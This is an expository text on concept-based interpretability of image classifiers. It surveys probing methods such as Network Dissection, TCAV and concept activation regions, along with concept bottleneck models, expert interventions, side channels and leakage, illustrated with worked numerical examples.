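Name transfer, as Marconato and colleagues describe it, needs inputs whose concepts are already known. Several methods apply the same idea to trained networks. They run a set of labelled examples, the *probe dataset*, through the network and look for something in the embedding that varies with the labels. The user can choose the concepts after training, without changing the network.

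### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named individual units. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. People had outlined objects, parts and materials in the images and labelled whole images by scene and texture. Software added the colour names.

In a convolutional layer, each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. To score unit $k$ against concept $c$, the method first finds the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. It then enlarges each grid to the size of its image and marks every pixel above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the area that people labelled with the concept, the score is the *intersection over union*:

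$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums include only images with labels in the concept's category, such as objects or textures. A perfect match scores 1. The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

This cutoff is low. If the marked and labelled areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to score 0.04, so a unit could count as a lamp detector even if 92% of its strongest responses fell outside the labelled lamps. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

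They also asked people whether the names fit. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's names, because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns that those units respond to. When Broden lacks the concept a unit responds to, the method can only give the unit a wrong name or leave it unnamed.

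In another experiment on the rotation problem, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units, which need not change any prediction. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This network's training had therefore produced axes that match human concepts much better than random ones do, although the class labels did not require it. This is probably because such networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which distinguishes the original axes from other directions.

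### Concepts as directions

A concept may also be spread over many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore look for a direction in the embedding space. The user collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets' embeddings at some layer. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images.

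The next step is to find out whether a small move in this direction would raise the score of a class. If $h_k$ computes the score of class $k$ from the embedding $z$, and $v$ is the CAV, the *sensitivity* of an image is the directional derivative

$$S(z) = \nabla h_k(z) \cdot v.$$

*Testing with CAVs* (TCAV) reports the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive.

Suppose the embedding has two dimensions. Two photographs of birds with striped wings lie at $(7, 3)$ and $(4, 7)$, and two random photographs lie at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The line $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2 = 4.9$ separates the pairs with the widest possible margin, since the left-hand side is 7.4 for both striped birds and 2.4 for both random photographs. The CAV is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$.

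Now suppose the rest of the network computes a species' score as $h(z) = 6z_1 - z_2^2$. The gradient is $(6, -2z_2)$, so

$$S(z) = 0.8 \times 6 - 0.6 \times 2z_2 = 4.8 - 1.2z_2.$$

Four photographs of the species, with $z_2$ equal to 1, 2, 3 and 5, have sensitivities of 3.6, 2.4, 1.2 and −1.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. If the class score were a weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$, as in the last layer of many classifiers, the gradient would be the same for every photograph and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

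Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors instead. In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test, while "striped" passed.

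In their most informative experiment, Kim and colleagues could check independently what the networks used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions naming the class, and replaced a different share of the captions with random words for each network. When tested on pictures without captions, all four still recognised cabs well, so they must have relied on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, the networks with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores rose accordingly. The experiment supports the method in a favourable case, because a caption and a cucumber are easy to show separately, unlike a bird's belly and its species.

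TCAV can also help experts find errors. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. The network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight.

### Concepts as regions

A concept need not correspond to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the network maps tigers to $(0, 0)$, zebras to $(1, 1)$, lions to $(0, 1)$ and cows to $(1, 0)$. A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The two pairs have the same midpoint, so any weighted sum of the coordinates has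 the same average for both.

Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that nearby embeddings tend to agree on whether the concept is present. They measure closeness with a kernel, such as $\kappa(z, z') = e^{-\|z - z'\|^2}$, and define the concept's density at $z$ as

$$\rho(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(z, z_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(z, z_n^{-}),$$

where $z_n^{+}$ are the embeddings of $N$ examples with the concept and $z_n^{-}$ those of $N$ examples without it. At $(0.1, 0.1)$, near the tigers, the striped examples contribute $(0.98 + 0.20)/2 = 0.59$ and the plain ones $0.44$, so the density is positive. The *concept activation region* is roughly the part of the space where it is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel draws the boundary more cheaply. Since this kernel depends only on distances, rotating the embedding space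 does not affect the result.

The regions classified new examples more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace TCAV with TCAR to relate a concept to a class. TCAR is the share of the class's images whose embeddings lie inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of the class's images that people had labelled with the concept. On CUB, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV, which had linked American crows to yellow wings.

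### Decodable does not mean used

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that a probe can address. The probe's accuracy shows whether the network encodes the concept, while the sensitivities are meant to show whether the network uses the concept for its prediction.

The answers can differ. In the example with striped wings, suppose another species has the score $3z_1 - 4z_2$. Its gradient is $(3, -4)$ everywhere, so its derivative along the CAV is $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$. The probe separates striped birds perfectly from the random photographs, yet moving an embedding along the CAV does not change this species' score.

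TCAR cannot detect whether a network uses a concept to classify, because its formula does not include the class score. Two networks with the same embedding but different final layers would have the same TCAR scores, even if only one of them used stripes. The correlation of 0.86 shows that the probe recovers human labels well, but it is weak evidence against TCAV, because TCAV is supposed to measure what raises the score for a crow, not what crows look like.

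Crabbé and van der Schaar also used CUB's class-level labels, which a probe can match using species information alone. For example, the probe's region for "white belly" can enclose the clusters of all white-bellied species.

The same doubt applies to Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. Their probes were 90% to 100% accurate at recovering the five grades that doctors use, and the researchers concluded that the network had identified the grades by itself. But doctors compute the grade from two scores, and both were among the network's inputs, so a probe might recover the grade only because the network passes those scores along. A probe trained directly on the inputs would have been a useful comparison.

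TCAV does use the class score, but it counts only whether each image's sensitivity is positive, which makes its score unstable for concepts with little influence. In the example with zero sensitivity, a slightly different set of random photographs would turn the CAV a little and make the sensitivities of all the species' photographs slightly positive or slightly negative together, so the TCAV score would jump between 0 and 1. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random examples grows. They also showed that the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink if some images have zero sensitivity, though averaging over several runs does reduce it.

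Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\tau$ is its standard deviation across possible CAVs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of 0.12 with $\tau = 0.3$ then counts as about 0.66 instead of 1. Under their assumptions, this value is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed in their experiments on CUB, so the main benefit is that the scores reflect the uncertainty better.

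Even a stable positive score can be misleading if the CAV mixes several concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. Suppose stripes have the direction $(1, 0)$ and redness the direction $(0, 1)$, but most of the striped examples are also red, so the probe finds $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the class score depends only on redness, with gradient $(0, 5)$, the sensitivity to "stripes" is $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ for every image. Using more random sets would not expose the mistake, because each one is compared with the same mostly red concept set.

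### The choice of examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much explanations depend on the probe dataset. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of Broden. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset, labelling one unit a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

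When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked a unit against the name from the other dataset, the score was usually below the cutoff of 0.04. This suggests that the two names are not usually both partly right, as they would be if a unit responded to both pool tables and horses.

The CAVs also differed between the datasets. For 32 concepts that appear in both, the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept averaged only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the probes for these concepts worked reasonably well within each dataset. In a space with many dimensions, quite different directions can separate the same examples, so the two probes may still have found the same concept. But even a good probe may not have found a single, definitive direction for its concept.

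A third method expressed each scene's prediction as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, the main concepts included "grandstand" and "ice rink" when the probe dataset was ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" when it was Pascal. For a cornfield, Pascal's list included "dog". Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences cause the disagreements. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but few datasets have concept labels, so there is often little choice.

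Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a network that classifies skin lesions, choosing different negative examples (images without the concept) could also substantially change what a CAV meant. A CAV can also include the concept's position. If all the striped objects are on the left of the image, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". CAVs for the same concept from different layers generally have different effects on the network. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and plotting where in the image a vector responds.

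On CUB, species is the main confounder. Schnoor and colleagues computed concept directions for ten attributes in two ways. The first was the difference between the average embeddings of all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. The second took this difference within each species and averaged it over species, so that differences between species could not produce it. The share of images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two versions. The second version needs labels that vary between photographs of the same species, so CUB's usual class-level labels would not work for it.

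A further result casts doubt on the assumption that networks recognise concepts first and then infer the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well models could learn concepts and classes, using a version of average precision that corrects for how common each one is. The median was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its species. For scenes, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "shower" 18.8%. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably doesn't rely on toilets alone. The comparison is uneven, though, because the concept models were linear classifiers on ready-made features, while the scene scores came from a network trained on those scenes.

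### Concepts missing from the list

Even if every probe worked and every concept with a positive score really influenced the class, the most important influence might be a property that nobody had labelled. A longer list of concepts makes this less likely but is harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find concepts in images, and the participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when given a list of 8 and 57% when given a list of 32.

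One way to find out how much is missing is to predict the network's output from the explanation alone. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, did this for methods that discover concepts without labels. Such an explanation gives, for each class $i$, a value $c_{i,k}(z)$ for each concept and a weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ for its importance. Their measure, SURF, simply adds them up,

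$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(z),$$

and compares the result with the network's scores for all classes. Earlier measures had used the concepts to reconstruct the embedding and then run the rest of the network on it, which is not something a person reading the explanation could do.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality. They used the network's own final weights as the perfect explanation, then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never used them. Another gave a better score to the fully random explanation than to the perfect one on its main metric. SURF's error in the predicted probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883, on a scale where 1 means no overlap with the network's probabilities.

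None of the seven discovery methods they tested was faithful by this standard. With five concepts per class on a 101-class task, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195, so about a fifth of the probability ended up on the wrong classes. Another method, ICE, matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that this puts those methods at a disadvantage when SURF applies the concepts to all images. SURF also works only on the final layer. But the same test would work for labelled concepts, and a large error would mean that the listed concepts and their weights leave out much of what determines the prediction.

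In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect a missing concept from its effect on the known ones. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But digging down brings this person closer to both, which they can't explain without the concept of depth.

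To find such cases in a network, they compare the directions of two labelled concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. Two labelled directions and one unlabelled direction are *frustrated* if the signs of their similarities conflict. In the example, depth has a negative relation to both distances, which would imply a positive relation between the distances, but that relation is also negative. The similarities count only differences in the embedding that affect the network's prediction, and they give most weight to cases where the prediction is uncertain.

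In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, this measure was significantly higher for the round one ($p = 0.005$), while ordinary cosine similarity did not differ significantly ($p = 0.12$). Parisini and colleagues also report frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the known ones. However, conflicting signs are not strictly a contradiction, since three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another all have negative similarities. A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept, but someone still has to identify it and collect labels for it.

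## Training a classifier to predict labelled concepts first

Probes are used to find concepts in a trained network, but the network's predictions may not depend on those concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) uses the concept labels during training instead. It has one unit for each concept and predicts the class from those units alone. Researchers had built such classifiers for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed how to turn a modern network into a CBM. They resized one layer to have as many units as there are concepts, and added a loss that trains each unit to match its concept label.

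### From concepts to a class, by hand

A CBM computes $h(g(x))$. The extractor $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept values, and the class predictor $h$ turns those values into class scores. To classify birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as $h$.

Suppose a small CBM distinguishes western grebes from horned grebes by three concepts: yellow bill ($b$), white throat ($t$) and red eye ($e$). Its class layer, with weights invented for this example, is

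$$\text{western} = 3b + 2t + e - 2, \qquad \text{horned} = -2b - t + 2e + 0.5.$$

In a photograph of a western grebe, the thin bill is hard to make out, and the extractor gives $b = 0.2$, $t = 0.6$ and $e = 0.9$. The scores are $0.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$ for the western grebe and $-0.4 - 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$ for the horned grebe. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the horned grebe a probability of 65%, so the model predicts the wrong species.

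A birdwatcher who can see the yellow bill sets $b$ to 1. The western grebe's score rises by $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ to 3.1, and the horned grebe's falls by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ to −0.3. The model now gives the western grebe a probability of 97%.

Replacing a predicted concept value in this way is an *intervention*, which changes a number in the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that often accompanies arthritis. Correcting the model's value for swelling could make its arthritis grade more accurate even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

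### Independent, sequential and joint training

The extractor and the class predictor each have their own loss, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

- *Independent* training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $h$ to predict the class from the true concept labels. At test time, $h$ receives predicted concepts for the first time.
- *Sequential* training fits $g$ first and then trains $h$ on its predictions, so $h$ can adapt to the extractor's typical mistakes.
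- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors in the class, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier. With a very large $\lambda$, it behaves like a sequential one.

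For birds, Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$. The loss sums over 112 concepts, so together the concepts have a weight of 1.12, against 1 for the species. For the knee X-rays, with ten concepts, they chose $\lambda = 1$. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and acknowledges that results depend heavily on this choice. In joint training, the class loss also changes the extractor, so it can push a concept value away from its label if that helps identify the species.

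### The original results

The table shows the 2020 models' errors on the two tasks. The knee grade runs from 0 to 3, and its error is given as root mean square error.

| Training | Wrong species (%) | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 17.5 | 0.441 |

Predicting concepts first lowered accuracy somewhat on the bird dataset, CUB, but not on the knee X-rays. On the X-rays, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training set to match the ordinary network. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because newer encoders have raised accuracy on CUB to about 90%.

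Koh and colleagues suggest a reason why a bottleneck can help. They analysed a simplified case in which all relationships are linear, the input has $d$ dimensions, and the concepts and the target contain noise with variances $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$. With plenty of training data, the independent CBM's avoidable error, divided by that of a model without concepts, is at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

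If there are a tenth as many concepts as input dimensions and the target is nine times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and people can label them more reliably than the target.

Training with concept labels also worked better than looking for the concepts afterwards. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9.3% of concept labels wrong, about three times the error of the CBMs.

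In another experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs. Each concept occurs in several species, and so against several backgrounds, which makes the background a less useful clue to the concept than to the species. But 48.2% is still about twice the CBMs' error rate on the original photographs, so the concept labels only reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

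### What corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of related concepts, such as all the possible wing colours. They chose these groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being identified.

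The independent models benefited most from corrections. Their class predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what an expert supplies. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two on the knee task, so the best training method depends on whether anyone will correct the model.

Corrections can also fail. When Koh and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the knee data, the concept units drifted away from their labels, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. Using a linear class predictor instead of a three-layer one also made corrections less effective, although the model was about as accurate before correction. They could not explain this. A model's accuracy on concepts and classes therefore does not show how well it will respond to an expert's corrections.

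In the sequential and joint bird models, the class layer receives raw scores instead of probabilities. A probability of 1 would require an infinite score, so a "present" correction sets the score to the 95th percentile of the unit's scores on the training images, and an "absent" correction sets it to the 5th. Corrections worked better on a joint model that passed on probabilities, but its error before any corrections was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

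The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and uses class-level labels. However, the researchers did not give the expert the true value of a concept that the photograph does not show, which would have been an unrealistic advantage.

### Concept whitening

Concept labels can also name some of a layer's axes without forcing every prediction through them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, make use of the freedom to rotate an embedding. Their method first *whitens* the layer, which means shifting and rescaling the embeddings so that every dimension has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two dimensions are correlated. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the concept labels can determine which rotation to use. If $m_j$ is the average whitened embedding of images that show concept $j$, the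 method looks for axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \cdot m_j,$$

while keeping all axes at right angles and of length one. Training alternates between improving the classifier and, every 20 batches of images, adjusting the rotation.

The concept labels can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise 365 types of place, and took concepts such as "airplane" and "bed" from another dataset in which people had drawn boxes around objects. They started from a trained network and needed only one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points across four networks.

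Concept whitening separated the concepts much better than adding a loss for classifying them. One measure of separation is the average similarity between embeddings of different concepts divided by the similarity within each concept, where lower is better. This ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network, 0.85 in a network with the extra loss, and 0.35 in a network with concept whitening. So a network can learn to predict concepts from its units and still represent them in nearly the same direction.

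A named axis may represent something simpler than its name suggests. When the researchers whitened the second layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. When they whitened the sixteenth layer, the highest-scoring images showed aeroplanes. Training aligns the axis with the direction that best matches the labelled concept at that layer, even if the layer cannot represent the concept itself.

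Correlated concepts cause another problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of "airplane" and "sky". Suppose their averages are $m_1 = (1, 0)$ and $m_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are about 53 degrees apart. The axes must be 90 degrees apart, so the best compromise is $q_1 = (0.95, -0.32)$ and $q_2 = (0.32, 0.95)$. Each axis then points about 18 degrees away from its concept's average. The researchers suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes that may be correlated.

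Most of the layer's axes also remain unlabelled. In the accuracy tests, each network had only three labelled axes among hundreds, and the predicted class could depend on any axis, labelled or not. A user can measure how much a labelled axis matters by shuffling its values between images and checking how much the classification loss grows. But the labelled axes together do not fully explain the classification, whereas the concepts in a CBM are supposed to.

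### What the labels settle, and what they cost

Concept labels give each unit its name, so nobody has to guess it from pictures or search for a match after training. Researchers can also use the labels to measure how well each unit predicts its concept on new images, but the labels don't show what else affects the unit. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which CBMs still gave values for certain concepts after researchers had covered the relevant part of the image. A correctly predicted value can also carry information about other concepts or the class, a problem called leakage.

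Concept labels are expensive, and according to *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), most applications have none. Some researchers therefore get labels from vision-language models.

Expert labels can have gaps. Radiologists had assessed 18 findings for the knee dataset, but they had checked for most of these only in patients who had shown clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and assumed the findings were absent. They then dropped eight findings that were absent in at least 95% of the training data, because the model had too few examples to learn them. The dropped findings included cysts, so a radiologist who sees a cyst cannot enter it into the model.

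The vocabulary of a CBM is therefore fixed. Adding a concept later means labelling images for it and retraining the model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons a vocabulary may be too small: labels are expensive, designers may want short explanations, and experts may not know all the relevant concepts.

### When the concepts are not enough

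A set of concepts is *incomplete* if knowing all of them still leaves the class uncertain, meaning that the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is greater than zero. Kalampalikis and colleagues give an example from clothing, where the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three are equally common, a model given only this concept can't be right about tops more than a third of the time.

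Researchers usually treat the 112 concepts of CUB as complete, because the class-level labels give each species a unique combination. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to 22 to study incomplete sets. But the full set is complete only if every concept is known for each bird, and a photograph that hides the belly and legs may not show enough of them to identify the species.

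The most common remedy is to give the class predictor more information than the labelled concepts contain. A *hybrid* CBM adds units without concept labels, which can learn anything that helps predict the class. These units are one kind of *side channel*, which is any route from the image to the class predictor that bypasses the labelled concepts.

In the grebe example, suppose a side channel adds 4 points to the horned grebe's score. After the birdwatcher's correction, the horned grebe would have 3.7 points and the western grebe 3.1, so the model would still get the species wrong. The birdwatcher could not tell which feature of the photograph produced those 4 points. It might even be the bill, since the side channel can carry its own version of a labelled concept. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that with a side channel, a user can no longer change one concept in isolation.

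### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to keep the extra capacity while tying it to the concepts. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept $i$, $c_i^{+}$ for when it is present and $c_i^{-}$ for when it is absent. It also predicts the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

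$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\, c_i^{+} + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^{-}.$$

For example, if $c_i^{+} = (2, 0)$, $c_i^{-} = (0, 1)$ and $p_i = 0.1$, the class predictor receives $(0.2, 0.9)$. If an expert says that the concept is present, $p_i$ becomes 1 and the class predictor receives $(2, 0)$. To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time.

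The vectors help most when the concepts are incomplete. In one test, models sorted photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using only six concepts. Six yes-or-no values have 64 combinations, so a strict bottleneck could predict at most 64 of the classes. The CEM was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without any concept labels. Correcting its predicted concepts also improved its accuracy, while correcting those of a hybrid CBM had little effect.

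The concept's name describes the probability, but the class predictor uses the vector, which makes the model harder to interpret. Because both vectors depend on the image, two birds with identical concepts can get different predictions even after an expert has corrected every concept. This can't happen in an ordinary CBM. The vector also carries information about the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" form separate clusters for birds with and without white wings, and that birds of the same species lie close together within each cluster.

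They interpret some of this extra information as a sign of quality. They trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM on a quarter of CUB's concepts, then used linear probes to predict the other three quarters from each bottleneck. The probes were 94.3% accurate for the CEM and 91.8% for the hybrid, and they concluded that the CEM's bottleneck is more interpretable. But CUB's class-level concept labels follow from the species, so probes would predict them accurately from any bottleneck that encodes the species well, whether or not a person could interpret it.

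The CEM also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than an ordinary CBM. The researchers suggest that even the vector for the wrong answer carries useful information about the class. This protects against a user's mistakes, but it also means the model partly ignores the user's corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that on CUB, replacing all predicted concepts with the true ones improved a CEM less than an ordinary CBM. The CEM may have gained less partly because it started out better, so the smaller gain does not prove that it bypasses its concepts.

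### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat the vectors of a CEM as a side channel too. In their general description, a model predicts concepts $c$ and a side channel $z$ from the image and combines them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z).$$

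One can switch off the side channel by replacing $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that does not depend on the image, such as the average of $p(z \mid x)$ over the training images. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same after this replacement.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task, adding two handwritten digits with the digits as concepts, did not require a side channel. A side channel can also make up for a class predictor that is too simple. A linear layer cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, but it can if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". So a model with a complete set of concepts and a readable linear layer may still depend on unreadable inputs.

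Debot and Marra add a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without the side channel. In a model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights shifted from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. It also made models respond better to corrections. For the digit task, most models with simple class predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The score also assumes that the concept values don't leak information about the class. If they do, a model could score 100% and still be misleading.

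### Corrections that make predictions worse

With a side channel, correcting a concept can make the class prediction worse. Suppose the "yellow bill" unit is often wrong in poor light, and the side channel signals poor light. The class predictor may learn to reverse the bill value whenever it gets that signal. If an expert then corrects the bill value, the signal stays the same, so the class predictor reverses the corrected value.

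In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often corrections do harm. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. One version of the training included a loss that rewards good predictions once all concepts are correct. With this loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average classification loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. This matters because a user would probably check only a few concepts.

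Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the classification loss. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%. Even without the penalty, the harm was usually small, with the average loss rising by about 0.005 at the worst point. Less complete concept sets led to more harm.

Marcou and colleagues address the mismatch directly by updating the side channel whenever someone corrects a concept. Their model learns how the concepts and the unnamed units vary together, and describes them with a joint normal distribution. If the corrected concept scores are $z_c$, the expected values of the unnamed units change from $\mu_r$ to

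$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ are the concept scores before the correction, $\Sigma_{cc}$ describes how the concepts vary together, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ how the unnamed units vary with them. With one concept of variance 1 and one unnamed unit whose covariance with it is 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the unnamed unit by 1. Marcou and colleagues report better accuracy than competing models on incomplete concept sets, and corrections remained effective. However, the update relies on correlations learned in training, so it can move the unnamed units the wrong way for an unusual bird, and the user has no means of noticing because those units still have no meaning that anyone can check.

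## When a correctly predicted concept carries other information

Suppose two species of bird, A and B, both have yellow wings. The "yellow wing" unit of a concept bottleneck model outputs $c = 0.9$ for photographs of A and $c = 0.6$ for photographs of B. Both values round to 1, or "present", so the unit's prediction is always correct. Suppose also that the class layer gives A a score of $20c$ and B a constant score of 15. A then scores 18 on photographs of A and 12 on photographs of B, so the model distinguishes the two species perfectly using a concept that they share.

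This is called *leakage*, because the value carries information beyond the concept in the unit's name. Leakage makes the explanation misleading, since yellow wings do not distinguish the species. It can also make a true correction harmful. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird of species B has yellow wings, $c$ becomes 1, A's score rises to 20, and the model wrongly switches its prediction from B to A.

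Information can also leak through the difference between two units' outputs. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) describes a model that gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" when it recognises a cat, and a slightly lower one when it recognises a dog. Both animals have fur and a tail, so neither concept separates them, but the class predictor can tell them apart by which probability is higher.

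### Predicting the class from irrelevant concepts

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* showed leakage in 2021 by training knee X-ray models with only one concept each and comparing them with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the oracle's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, while the jointly trained models' error was between 0.44 and 0.50. A unit that carried only its own concept could not predict the grade better than the concept's true value, so the joint models must have passed other information through that unit.

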